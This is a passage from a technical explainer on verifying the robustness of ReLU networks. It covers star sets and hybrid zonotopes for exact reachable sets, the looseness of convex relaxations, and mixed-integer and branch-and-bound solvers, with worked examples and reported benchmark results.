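The first neuron is always on and the other two are unstable. Cutting at the second neuron gives two pieces. Where it is on, x₁ is at least 1, so the third neuron is on too and the half with the third neuron off is empty. Where the second neuron is off, the third can be on or off. That leaves three pieces, but one of them is a segment that already forms an edge of another. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues checks whether the clamped half of a cut lies inside the other half, and drops it if so. Two pieces go on to the second layer, which has the pre-activations

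−y₁ + y₃ − 0.5 and y₁ − y₂ + 0.5,

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the outputs of the first layer. After the second ReLU, the set consists of a triangle with corners (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0, 2), and a segment that extends from the triangle up to (0, 5). The paper gives the range of the second coordinate as 1 to 2, but this is its range over the triangle alone. The centre of the ball already produces (0, 3).

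### Three ways to store a polytope

The cost of each step depends on how the program stores a polytope.

| Format | What it stores | Mapping and clamping | Cutting at a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality list | the inequalities Ay ≤ b | can be very expensive | adds one inequality |
| Vertex list | the corners | maps each corner | needs every edge that crosses the cut |
| Star set | a centre, basis vectors, and inequalities on their coefficients | multiplies the centre and basis vectors by a matrix | adds one inequality |

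A list of inequalities is hard to update when a map loses dimensions, as every clamping step does. The program must eliminate variables, and the result can need far more inequalities than the original. The ball around a 28 by 28 image needs only 1,568 inequalities. If the first layer has five neurons with generic weights, the ball's image is a zonotope in five dimensions with 784 generators. Every choice of four generators gives two parallel faces, so the list needs about 31 billion inequalities.

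A vertex list is no shorter here, since this zonotope has about as many corners as faces, and the ball itself has about 10^236 corners. Vertex lists suit networks with few inputs, because the ball then has few corners (32 for five inputs).

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid both problems by storing each piece as a star set,

{c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Cα ≤ d}.

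Here c is the centre, the vᵢ are the basis vectors, and the inequalities Cα ≤ d restrict the coefficients. An affine map changes c and the vᵢ but does not change the inequalities. Clamping is also a matrix multiplication, and a cut adds one inequality on α. For the five-neuron layer, a star needs 784 basis vectors with five entries each and the original 1,568 inequalities.

In the small network, the star for the triangle has centre (−1.5, 1) and basis vectors (−1, 2) and (1, 0). Its coefficients are x₁ and x₂ themselves. They satisfy the four inequalities of the ball and three more from the cuts:

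x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1.5.

Three of these seven inequalities would be enough to describe the triangle, but the program does not need to find out which.

For a network with N neurons, each star gains at most N inequalities, and the number of coefficients stays equal to the number of inputs. Star sets reduce the computation needed for each piece, but they do not reduce the number of activation patterns in the ball, so the number of stars can still reach 2^N.

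Because the coefficients always refer to the original inputs, each star also records which part of the ball it came from. If a star reaches a forbidden region of the output space, adding the region's inequalities to the star's constraints gives exactly the inputs that the network maps from that part of the ball into the region. The union of these inputs over all stars is the complete set of violating inputs, whereas gradient search returns one input at a time.

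### Measured piece counts and times

Both groups tested their algorithms on the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which Katz and colleagues used for Reluplex. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The input sets are boxes with unequal sides, and rescaling the inputs that vary turns them into L-infinity balls.

Tran and colleagues stored the polyhedra as lists of inequalities and ran the computation on four cores. They needed between 16 and 345 polyhedra for the six cases they report, compared with a theoretical limit of 2^300. Each case took between 249 and 4,638 seconds, or about 10 to 16 seconds per polyhedron in the final list. The number of polyhedra depends on the input box as well as the network. Network N2_9 produced 188 polyhedra when the other aircraft was approaching head-on but only 16 when it was ahead and moving away.

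The last two layers usually took more than half of the time, because they receive the most polyhedra and these have the most inequalities.

The star-set paper reports a rerun of the inequality-list method on 90 cores, so three cases can be compared directly. In all three, the other aircraft is ahead and moving away.

| Network | Polyhedra | Inequality lists, 4 cores | Inequality lists, 90 cores | Star sets, 90 cores |
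|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2_9 | 16 | 249 s | 233 s | 6.3 s |
| N5_7 | 34 | 523 s | 275 s | 7.7 s |
| N3_8 | 295 | 3,283 s | 770 s | 15.2 s |

On the same number of cores, star sets are 36 to 51 times faster. The extra cores hardly help N2_9, probably because it has too few polyhedra to occupy them all.

Tran and colleagues also report that star sets were on average 19 times faster than Reluplex, but Reluplex ran without parallel computing. On network N2_8, the star method took 790 seconds on one core and Reluplex took 653. A Reluplex run settles one yes-or-no question, while the star method produces a set that can be used to settle many. The set for N2_8 has 421 stars. For a different safety condition, 60 of them reached the forbidden region, and assembling the complete set of violating inputs took another second.

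Image classifiers are much harder for these methods. Tran and colleagues let seven pixels of a handwritten 1 vary by up to 0.7 and computed exact sets on four cores. This took 142 seconds for a network with 141 neurons and 223 seconds for one with 250. The computation for a network with 1,000 neurons did not finish within the ten-minute limit. Each network has one output, so the exact set is an interval, but the algorithm still had to work through all the pieces to find the two endpoints. The interval was 0.9099 to 0.9561 for the 141-neuron network and 0.9901 to 0.9934 for the 250-neuron network.

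Tran and colleagues used star sets, let all 784 pixels vary, and searched for the largest radius at which they could prove robustness. The exact method found a radius of 0.0036 within an hour for a network with 140 neurons. It ran out of time on the other four networks, which had between 250 and 4,000 neurons. Neither paper gives piece counts for its image classifiers.

### One formula with yes/no choices

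A hybrid zonotope describes a union of polytopes without listing them. It has the ordinary generators of a zonotope, whose coefficients range from −1 to 1, and binary generators, whose coefficients must be exactly −1 or 1. All the coefficients together must also satisfy a set of linear equations. Each choice of values for the binary coefficients gives a polytope, possibly empty, and the hybrid zonotope is the union of these polytopes.

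Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, build such a description from single ReLUs. Let v be a pre-activation between −1 and 1, and u = ReLU(v). The pairs (v, u) form two segments, from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and on to (1, 1). Four ordinary coefficients ξ₁ to ξ₄ and one yes/no coefficient b describe both:

v = (ξ₁ + ξ₂)/2

u = (1 + ξ₁)/2

ξ₁ = ξ₃ + b − 1

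ξ₂ = ξ₄ + b + 1.

If b = 1, the last equation becomes ξ₂ = ξ₄ + 2. Both coefficients lie between −1 and 1, so ξ₂ must be 1 and ξ₄ must be −1. Then u = v = (1 + ξ₁)/2, which ranges from 0 to 1, so the neuron is on. If b = −1, the third equation gives ξ₁ = −1 in the same way. Then u = 0 and v ranges from −1 to 0, so the neuron is off.

A whole network can be described with a suitably scaled copy of this description for each ReLU, plus an equation that ties the ReLU's pre-activation to the previous layer's outputs. Ortiz and colleagues count four ordinary generators, one yes/no generator and three equations per neuron. They include all neurons, but a stable neuron is affine over the ball and does not need a copy. A ball with d inputs therefore needs d + 4u ordinary generators, u yes/no generators and 3u equations, where u is again the number of unstable neurons. An ACAS Xu network needs at most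 1,205 ordinary generators, 300 yes/no generators and 900 equations.

One of their example networks has two inputs and 40 ReLUs and approximates cos(x₁) + sin(x₂) on the ball of radius 5 around the origin. Only 829 of the 2^40 (about a trillion) combinations of yes/no choices satisfy the equations, and each of these corresponds to an activation pattern that occurs in the ball. The size of the formula does not depend on how many combinations satisfy the equations.

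### Easy to write down, hard to question

Testing whether an output y belongs to the set means finding coefficients that satisfy all the equations and produce y. For fixed yes/no choices this is a linear program, but there are up to 2^u combinations of choices. Finding the lowest margin involves the same choices. Zhang and Xu (2022) note in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* that even checking whether a hybrid zonotope is empty requires solving a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

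Unless P = NP, no way of reading the formula can avoid this for every network. A program can write the formula for the MaxCut network in polynomial time. Over the ball, that network's output takes every value from 0 to 2ε · MaxCut(G), so the number 2εk belongs to the reachable set exactly when the graph G has a cut of size at least k. Testing whether even one number belongs to the set is therefore NP-hard.

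Answering the same questions from an explicit list takes one linear program per polytope. Building the list requires only one search, while the formula may require a new search for every question. The formula can still be faster when there are few questions, because a solver need not examine every combination. Zhang and Xu checked whether a system with a small neural controller could enter a star-shaped danger zone. One mixed-integer program took 0.016 seconds, compared with 0.063 seconds for the linear programs over a list of polytopes. The two methods used different solvers, so the comparison is rough.

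Ortiz and colleagues applied their formula to a network with ten ReLUs that separates handwritten ones from sevens with 99.5% accuracy. They varied all 784 pixels around the average image of each digit, in proportion to each pixel's standard deviation, and computed the exact range of the output. At about 0.3 standard deviations, the range already included misclassifications. The network's small size matters because ten neurons allow few combinations.

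### Sharpness

Letting each yes/no coefficient of a hybrid zonotope take any value between −1 and 1 gives a polytope called the relaxation, which is easy to analyze and always contains the convex hull of the original set. Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, call a hybrid zonotope sharp if its relaxation equals the convex hull. Sharpness is a property of the formula rather than the set, since two formulas for the same set can have different relaxations.

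The formula for one ReLU is sharp. If b may be any number between −1 and 1, its last two equations require only that ξ₁ ≤ b ≤ ξ₂. Such a b exists whenever ξ₁ ≤ ξ₂. In terms of v and u, this gives

u ≥ 0, u ≥ v and u ≤ (v + 1)/2.

These inequalities describe the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is the convex hull of the two segments.

The worst margin depends only on the convex hull of the reachable set, so with a sharp formula for the whole set, one linear program would compute the worst margin. So unless P = NP, no fast method can produce a sharp formula for every network, although a fast method can produce an exact formula for every network.

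Relaxing each neuron separately can lose sharpness even with two neurons. Suppose both have the same pre-activation x, between −1 and 1. Their outputs u₁ and u₂ are always equal, so u₁ − u₂ is always 0. After relaxation, each neuron has its own triangle, so at x = 0, u₁ can be 1/2 while u₂ is 0. The relaxed difference can therefore reach 1/2.

Glunt and colleagues show that affine maps and Cartesian products, which place independent sets side by side, preserve sharpness. Combining the two ReLU formulas in a Cartesian product therefore preserves it too. The equation that gives both neurons the same input causes the loss of sharpness, and every network needs such equations to connect its layers.

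They also give a formula for unions that preserves sharpness and adds one yes/no generator per set. Given the list of polytopes, one can therefore write a sharp formula whose size is proportional to the list's. Without the list, one can use the reformulation-linearization technique, which multiplies the constraints by products of the yes/no variables and replaces each product with a new variable. Products of more variables give tighter relaxations, and products of all the variables give the convex hull. But u variables have 2^u possible products, so the sharp formula can be exponentially larger than the original.

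Zhang and Xu claim that relaxation gives the convex hull of a reachable set when the formula is built with their own algorithm. They state that this is false for arbitrary hybrid zonotopes. The claim therefore does not cover the compact formula of Ortiz and colleagues. Zhang and Xu's algorithm cuts the set at each unstable neuron and joins the two pieces with a union formula, which copies the whole description each time. Ten unstable neurons can lead to 1,023 yes/no generators instead of ten.

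Their lemma for the union of two polytopes is correct, but the extension to whole networks fails with two neurons. Take one input x between −1 and 1 and the pre-activations x and x + 0.5. After the first ReLU, the set consists of the segments from (0, −0.5) to (0, 0.5) and from (0, 0.5) to (1, 1.5). Its relaxation is the triangle with these three points as corners, which agrees with the lemma. The second ReLU splits this triangle where the second coordinate is zero. The point (0.25, 0) is on that line and on the triangle's edge from (0, −0.5) to (1, 1.5), so it stays in the relaxation. The true outputs form the segments from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5) and from (0, 0.5) to (1, 1.5), and every point of their convex hull with first coordinate 0.25 has a second coordinate of at least 0.375. The relaxation is therefore still a valid outer bound, but it is larger than the hull.

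## What convex approximations lose

The exact reachable set is impractical to compute for most image classifiers, so many verifiers replace it with a larger convex set, called a convex relaxation, that is easy to optimise over. The relaxation contains every real output, so its lowest margin is at most the true worst margin. If this bound is positive, the network is robust on the ball, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the point with the lowest margin may not be an output of the network.

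### The triangle around one ReLU

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation v ranges from l to h, with l below zero and h above. As with the range from −1 to 1 in the hybrid zonotope example, the convex hull of the ReLU's graph is a triangle. Its corners are now (l, 0), (0, 0) and (h, h), and three inequalities describe it:

u ≥ 0, u ≥ v and u ≤ h(v − l)/(h − l).

A linear program can use these inequalities in place of the ReLU. The set they define, called the triangle relaxation, is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between its input bounds.

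The two lower sides of the triangle follow the ReLU exactly, so only the upper side adds error. For v ≤ 0, the gap between the upper side and the ReLU is h(v − l)/(h − l), which grows as v rises. For v ≥ 0, it is −l(h − v)/(h − l), which shrinks. The gap is therefore largest at v = 0, where it equals

−lh/(h − l).

The largest gap is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1, and 1.2 for a range from −3 to 2. It is always between half and all of the distance from zero to the nearer end of the range, so the approximation adds little error at a neuron whose range barely crosses zero.

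The gap matters when the neuron's weight in the margin is negative, because minimising the margin then raises u to the inexact side. A positive weight lowers u onto the two exact sides instead. In the MaxCut network, the margin subtracts the rival class's score g, so minimising it raises u for every neuron.

For the triangle graph on the cube [0, 1]³, each edge contributes |xᵢ − xⱼ|, the sum of two ReLUs with pre-activations between −1 and 1. The relaxation lets these ReLUs rise to (1 + xᵢ − xⱼ)/2 and (1 + xⱼ − xᵢ)/2, which add up to 1, so each of the three edges can contribute 1 at any input, even at the centre of the cube, where g is 0. The relaxed maximum of g is therefore 3, although the true maximum is 2. With the correct class's score set to 2.5, as before, the true worst margin is 0.5, but the relaxation gives −0.5.

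### Neurons relaxed one at a time

No input can cut all three edges of a triangle at once, but relaxing the six neurons separately loses this constraint. Each relaxation bounds a neuron's output using only that neuron's own pre-activation, so it omits how the outputs depend on one another.

In the two-neuron layer of Mao and colleagues, both pre-activations range from −3 to 2, so the triangle relaxation limits each neuron's output u to at most 0.4(v + 3), where v is its pre-activation. At the input (−1, 0), both pre-activations are 0.5, so both ReLU outputs are 0.5, but the triangles allow each output to be anything from 0.5 to 1.4.

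| Set passed to the next layer | Area | Largest u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| true image | 0.5 | 2 |
| convex hull of the image | 2 | 2 |
| one triangle per neuron | 3.28 | 2.8 |
| one interval per neuron | 4 | 4 |

*PRIMA* (2021) notes that the product of the single-neuron convex hulls is larger than the convex hull of the whole layer by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

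Even one unstable neuron can cause an error, because its triangle relaxation leaves out how the neuron's inputs relate to the rest of the network. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the larger of x₁ and x₂, so its output never exceeds 1 on [0, 1]². At the input (1, 1), the neuron's pre-activation is 0, but the triangle allows an output of 0.5, which raises the upper bound on the network's output to 1.5.

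For some functions, choosing a different network that computes the same function makes the bounds exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that convex piecewise linear functions of one variable can be computed by ReLU networks that have exact bounds under the triangle relaxation. But Mao and colleagues report, in the same line of work, that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers on [0, 1]² has exact triangle bounds.

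### Errors in later layers

A verifier needs bounds l and h for every unstable neuron before it can construct the triangles. After the first layer, it computes these bounds from the relaxed values of earlier layers, so errors in those layers make later triangles larger.

Suppose a neuron after the two-neuron layer has the pre-activation u₁ + u₂ − 2.4. The true pre-activation never exceeds −0.4, so the neuron is always off. With one triangle per neuron, the upper bound is 0.4, so the verifier treats the neuron as unstable and adds another triangle, which introduces further error.

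Such errors can grow exponentially with depth. This happens in a network whose hidden layers each have two neurons with the same pre-activation, like the pair in the previous section. If the relaxed range of this pre-activation is from −r to r, relaxing each neuron separately to a triangle allows the two outputs to differ by up to r/2, although they are always equal. The next layer's pre-activation is four times this difference, so its relaxed range is from −2r to 2r. If the network's input is between −1 and 1, the bounds after ten layers are −1,024 and 1,024, although the true value is always 0.

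The same mechanisms operate in ordinary networks as in this contrived one. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists three sources of looseness. The method relaxes each layer over a box of separate pre-activation ranges, although the pre-activations are correlated. It computes these ranges recursively, so looseness in earlier layers carries over to later ones. It also adds a little more looseness at every unstable neuron.

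### The single-neuron barrier

Many verifiers are less accurate than the triangle relaxation because they simplify it further for speed. They replace its two lower sides with a single line u ≥ αv, where α is between 0 and 1, so that every neuron has one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. Working backwards from the margin, layer by layer, the verifier replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower bound and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper bound. When only the inputs are left, it minimises the resulting linear function over the ball with the formula a·c + b − ε‖a‖₁, without solving a linear program.

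Better ways of choosing these lines had steadily improved the bounds, and Salman and colleagues studied how much further such improvements could go. They showed that the existing methods based on linear relaxations of separate neurons fit into one framework, and that no method in it can beat the full triangle relaxation. The framework includes dual methods, which penalize violations of the network's equations and search for the penalties that give the best lower bound. These methods can start from the original non-convex problem without using the triangle relaxation, but the best bound they can reach is the same as the triangle relaxation's.

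To compute this limit, the experiment solved two linear programs per hidden neuron for each image to find the tightest ranges the triangles allow, then one more for each wrong class. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons needs about 400 linear programs per image. The study took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

The table gives upper bounds on the robust error of networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of MNIST test images for which the ball contains a misclassified point. The exact solver was limited to one hour per image, and its result is a range where it reached that limit.

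| Training | ε | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, solving the relaxation exactly improves the fast bound by about 10 percentage points. The improved bound is still at least 27 points from the true value, and no choice of bounding lines can narrow that gap.

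Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could prove safe, using ten images from each data set. On MNIST, the proven radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which PGD found a misclassified input, for networks with standard or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Part of this gap comes from PGD, which may miss nearer misclassified inputs. But when Carlini and colleagues tested small networks, a gradient attack typically overestimated the distance to the nearest misclassified input by little more than a tenth, so the relaxation probably causes most of the gap.

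The barrier is much lower for networks produced by certified training, because their weights keep the relaxation's bounds tight. Salman and colleagues therefore say the barrier need not prevent anyone from training a provably robust network. It still limits what these methods can prove about a network someone else has trained.

### Relaxing more than one neuron at a time

One way past the barrier is to keep a neuron's inputs in the relaxation. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, use the convex hull of all pairs of an input vector and the neuron's output, with the inputs ranging over a box. For the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [0, 1]², this gives the upper bounds

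u ≤ x₁ and u ≤ 1 − x₂.

The second inequality limits x₂ + u to at most 1, its exact maximum, which the triangle relaxation overestimates. For a neuron with many inputs, the hull may need exponentially many such inequalities. But given a point outside the hull, an algorithm can find an inequality the point violates in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a solver can add inequalities only as needed.

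Multi-neuron relaxations instead bound several neurons of a layer together. k-ReLU takes a group of k unstable neurons and a polytope that contains their pre-activations. As *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes, the method cuts the polytope into 2^k pieces, one for each combination of neurons being on or off. It then computes the corners of every piece and takes the convex hull of all the corners.

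The gain comes from inequalities that link the pre-activations. If the polytope is a box, the joint hull is only the product of the k triangles. In the two-neuron layer, adding v₁ + v₂ ≤ 1 to the box lowers the bound on u₁ + u₂ from 2.8 to the correct value of 2.

The hull has 2k dimensions, so computing it exactly is practical only for small groups. *PRIMA* computes the hull approximately, which is faster, and also handles activation functions other than the ReLU.

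Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared their relaxation with the triangle relaxation and with kPoly, a verifier that uses k-ReLU. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust, excluding misclassified ones. The last column counts the images for which a gradient attack found no violation, so no method could have verified more.

| Network | Triangle | kPoly | Neuron with its inputs | No violation found |
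|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×100 | 201 | 441 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9×100 | 223 | 369 | 384 | 820 |
| MNIST, 6×200 | 344 | 574 | 601 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9×200 | 307 | 506 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 242 | 347 | 436 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 743 | 736 | 771 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 373 | 399 | 398 | 482 |

On the four fully connected networks, kPoly verified 65% to 119% more images than the triangle relaxation. On the large convolutional network, which had certified training, kPoly verified slightly fewer, perhaps because it partly relies on faster, looser bounds. Even the better of the two newer methods leaves several hundred images undecided on each fully connected network. Some of these may contain violations that the attack missed.

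Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also built a fast version of their method, which substitutes bounds backwards through the network and selects one of their inequalities per neuron. It verified more images than the triangle's linear programs on every network except the large convolutional one. On the 9×200 network, it took 57 seconds per image on average, compared with 47 minutes for the linear programs.

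### A gap that exact hulls leave

Larger groups of neurons give tighter relaxations, but Mao and colleagues prove that even a group containing the whole layer does not remove the error completely.

Their example feeds the output of the two-neuron layer into

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

which takes four more ReLUs. On the triangular part of the first layer's image, where u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, f equals 2 − (u₁ + u₂), which is at least 1. On the segment that extends along the horizontal axis from 1 to 2, f equals u₁, which is also at least 1, and the vertical segment is the same by symmetry. The true minimum is therefore 1.

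The convex hull of the image also contains the unreachable point (1, 1), where f is 0. A method that passes the hull to the next layer must include (1, 1), so its lower bound on f is at most 0. If f − 0.5 is a classifier's margin, the true worst margin is 0.5, but the method's lower bound is at most −0.5.

In a layer-by-layer method, constraints from later layers cannot exclude an unreachable point that an earlier layer's relaxation included. The method relates only neighbouring layers, and each later relaxation must cover every input that the earlier relaxations allow.

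The error can be as large as one likes. For every threshold T and every input polytope with more than one point, Mao and colleagues construct a network whose lower bound is at least T below its true minimum, even if the method computes the exact hull at every layer. After reducing the input to one number x between −1 and 1, the network applies the layer with pre-activations x + 1 and x, whose image is the bent path from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1). The rest of the network computes

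2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 0.5|.

This is at least T everywhere on the path, but it is 0 at (1, 0.5), the midpoint of the path's ends.

Multiplying the output weights by T also multiplies the true range of the output by T, so a large absolute error is not very informative by itself. Mao and colleagues therefore prove that the ratio of the relaxed range to the true range can be arbitrarily large too. The same bent path illustrates the reason. On it, u₂ is ReLU(x) and u₁ − 1 is x, so

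u₂ − ReLU(u₁ − 1)

is always zero. At the hull's point (1, 0.5), however, it equals 0.5. The network computes ReLU(x) twice and subtracts one copy from the other. If both copies were in the same layer, the layer's hull would include the fact that they are equal. Because they are in different layers, it does not.

A relaxation can also take the exact convex hull of several consecutive layers together. A block that covers the whole network gives exact bounds, since that is the original problem. Mao and colleagues show that blocks covering any smaller fixed share of the depth, even 99%, do not always give exact bounds. They separate the two halves of the example with layers that pass values on unchanged, adding enough of them that no block reaches both halves. For blocks that cover 90% of the depth, 55 such layers are enough. The network then has 60 layers, counting affine maps and ReLUs separately,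 and each block covers 54.

A verifier could recognise and delete these idle layers, so the padded networks are not hard in practice. But because such networks exist, no relaxation of this kind can have a guarantee that holds for all networks. Mao and colleagues prove similar results for other common activation functions, including the logistic sigmoid and tanh.

The theorem would hold even if every layer's hull could be computed instantly, so it is separate from NP-hardness, which concerns computing time. With a single hidden layer, the exact hull gives the correct lowest margin even when the output set is non-convex, because only an affine map follows. The MaxCut network is therefore hard only because its hull is hard to compute. With more hidden layers, another ReLU acts on the points that the hull has added, and the resulting outputs can have lower margins than any real output.

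### Two ways back to exactness

The first way is to add neurons that leave the network's outputs unchanged. Suppose the output y of a network ranges from m to n over the ball. Mao and colleagues append the function

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n),

which clips y to this range. The network never leaves the range, so clipping changes none of its outputs on the ball. But for any number y, the difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and n − m. This is a pair of linear inequalities, so it also holds throughout the layer's hull. However loose the earlier bounds were, the final ones are m and n.

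In the example with |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the true range is from 1 to 2. Two extra ReLUs raise the lower bound from 0 to the correct value of 1.

The construction requires already knowing m and n, and m is the answer to the worst-case problem if y is the margin, so it is not a verification method, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge. Its value is theoretical. It shows that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network for which exact layer hulls give exact bounds, whereas the triangle relaxation fails to give exact bounds for any network that computes the maximum of two numbers. In principle, one could train a network to take such a favourable form.

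For some functions, a network form that suits convex relaxation is easy to find. To compute the maximum of d numbers on [0, 1]^d, a network can take the larger of the first two, compare it with the third, and so on. Each comparison uses one unstable neuron, and a relaxation that includes the neuron's inputs bounds each step exactly. k-ReLU would not help here because it groups only unstable neurons, and each layer has just one.

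The second way is to split the ball into convex parts. If every layer maps a part to a convex polytope, taking hulls adds nothing, and the bounds on that part are exact. The smallest bound over all parts is then the true minimum. In the two-neuron example, three parts are enough to find the minimum of f:

- the inputs where the second neuron is off, whose image is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0)
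- the inputs where the second neuron is on and the first is off, whose image is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2)
- the inputs where both neurons are on, whose image is the triangle.

The minimum of f is 1 on each of these images, and (1, 1) belongs to none of them.

The drawback of splitting is that the number of parts can grow exponentially. Mao and colleagues compare two procedures that split the input at unstable neurons. The first uses a single-neuron relaxation and continues until every neuron is stable. The second uses exact layer hulls and stops as soon as every layer's image of a part is convex, so its worst-case number of parts is never larger than the first's. For the maximum of d numbers, the first procedure needs 2^(d−1) parts, or 524,288 when d = 20, while the second needs only one.

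The comparison favours exact hulls in two ways. First, a practical solver with triangle bounds can stop splitting a part as soon as the bound on it is positive, long before every neuron there is stable. Second, the comparison counts parts but not the computation each one needs, and computing a layer's exact hull or checking whether its image is convex can be very slow. Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work. Unless P = NP, no such algorithm can keep both the number of parts and the work on each part polynomial for every network.

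## Exact worst-case search in practice

Complete verifiers combine a convex relaxation with case-splitting so that they don't have to enumerate every piece of the reachable set. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the margin over part of the ball, and the solver splits that part only if the bound is too low to prove the margin positive there. A single positive bound can rule out millions of activation patterns.

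### A yes/no variable for each unstable neuron

Tjeng and colleagues write the worst-case problem as a mixed-integer program. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation v lies between l and h, with l below zero and h above. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and constrains the neuron's output u as follows:

u ≥ 0

u ≥ v

u ≤ h·a

u ≤ v − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last line becomes u ≤ v. Together with u ≥ v, this gives u = v, and v is nonnegative because u is. If a = 0, the third line gives u ≤ 0, so u is 0 and v is at most 0. The last line then becomes v ≥ l, which always holds. The four inequalities therefore allow exactly the points on the ReLU's graph with v between l and h.

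A stable neuron needs no binary variable. The constraints also include the 2d inequalities that define the ball. The lowest margin that satisfies all the constraints is the worst margin, and the solution contains an input that attains it.

A solver starts by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For a given v, the output u can then be largest at a = (v − l)/(h − l), where the last two inequalities give the same limit. That limit is h(v − l)/(h − l), the upper side of the triangle relaxation.

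The encoding is correct for any l and h that enclose the true range, so one could use −1,000 and 1,000 for every neuron. The triangle's largest gap, −lh/(h − l), would then be 500, whereas tight bounds give a gap of 2/3 for a neuron that ranges from −1 to 2. With gaps of 500, the linear program gives an almost useless bound on the margin until the solver has fixed nearly all the yes/no variables.

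Tighter bounds also show that some neurons are stable, and removing the binary variable for each of these halves the number of combinations. Since computing tight bounds takes time, Tjeng and colleagues first use interval arithmetic, then solve linear programs only for the neurons not yet proved stable.

### Branch and bound on two neurons

To decide whether a ball contains a misclassified input, a solver keeps a list of parts of the ball, which at first contains only the whole ball. It then repeats these steps:

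1. Take a part from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin there.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the part.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input that the relaxation suggests. If the margin is negative, stop, because this input is misclassified.
4. If it is not, pick an unstable neuron, split the part into the inputs where that neuron is on and those where it is off, and add both to the list.

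If the list runs empty, the network is robust on the ball.

Take the two-neuron layer of Mao and colleagues on the box [−1, 1]² again, and let the margin be

2.6 − u₁ − u₂.

As before, each triangle caps the neuron's output at 0.4(v + 3), so the relaxed sum u₁ + u₂ reaches 2.8 and the lower bound over the whole ball is −0.2. The relaxation attains this bound at (−1, 0), among other inputs, but the true margin there is 1.6. Both yes/no variables equal 0.7 at this point, so the linear program does not settle whether either neuron is active.

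| Part of the ball | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| everything | −0.2 | split on neuron 1 |
| neuron 1 off | 0.6 | discard |
| neuron 1 on | −0.2 | split on neuron 2 |
| both on | 1.6 | discard |
| neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 0.6 | discard |

When neuron 1 is off, only u₂ remains, and it is at most 2. When neuron 1 is on, u₁ equals v₁, but the triangle relaxation for neuron 2 is unchanged. At (−1, −1), v₁ is 2 and the relaxation allows u₂ to be 0.8, so the bound does not improve. After the second split, no relaxation remains. The sum v₁ + v₂ is at most 1 if both neurons are on, and v₁ is at most 2 if only neuron 1 is on.

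Every remaining part has a positive bound, so the network is robust. To find the worst margin, the solver also records the lowest true margin found so far and discards a part only when its bound is at least that high. The input (−1, −1) has a true margin of 0.6, and every part ends with a bound of at least 0.6, so the worst margin is exactly 0.6.

The yes-or-no question can take much less work. If the constant were 3 instead of 2.6, the first bound would be 0.2 and the solver would finish without splitting. The balls that take a lot of work tend to be those whose worst margin is close to zero.

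A solver can also split on an input coordinate. Cutting the box at x₂ = 0 shrinks the ranges of both neurons in each half. For x₂ ≤ 0, v₁ runs from −1.5 to 2 and v₂ from −3 to 0.5. The triangles for these ranges allow a sum of at most 16/7, so the margin is at least 0.31. The half with x₂ ≥ 0 is the mirror image and has the same bound, so a single cut proves robustness.

Input splitting works well when there are few inputs, but halving every coordinate of a 784-pixel image just once would create 2^784 boxes. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLU neurons on larger networks. Neuron splitting also ends after at most u splits along any branch, because no unstable neuron is left by then. Halving boxes can bring the bounds as close as one likes to the exact worst margin but may never reach it, since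 a kink can always remain inside one of the boxes.

### What the leading solvers add

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won the verification competition in both 2025 and 2026. It usually replaces linear programs with the backward substitution of linear bounds, which a graphics processor can do for many parts of the ball at the same time. The α in the name stands for the slopes of the lower lines u ≥ αv, which the program improves by gradient ascent. It can stop at any time, because every slope it tries gives a valid bound.

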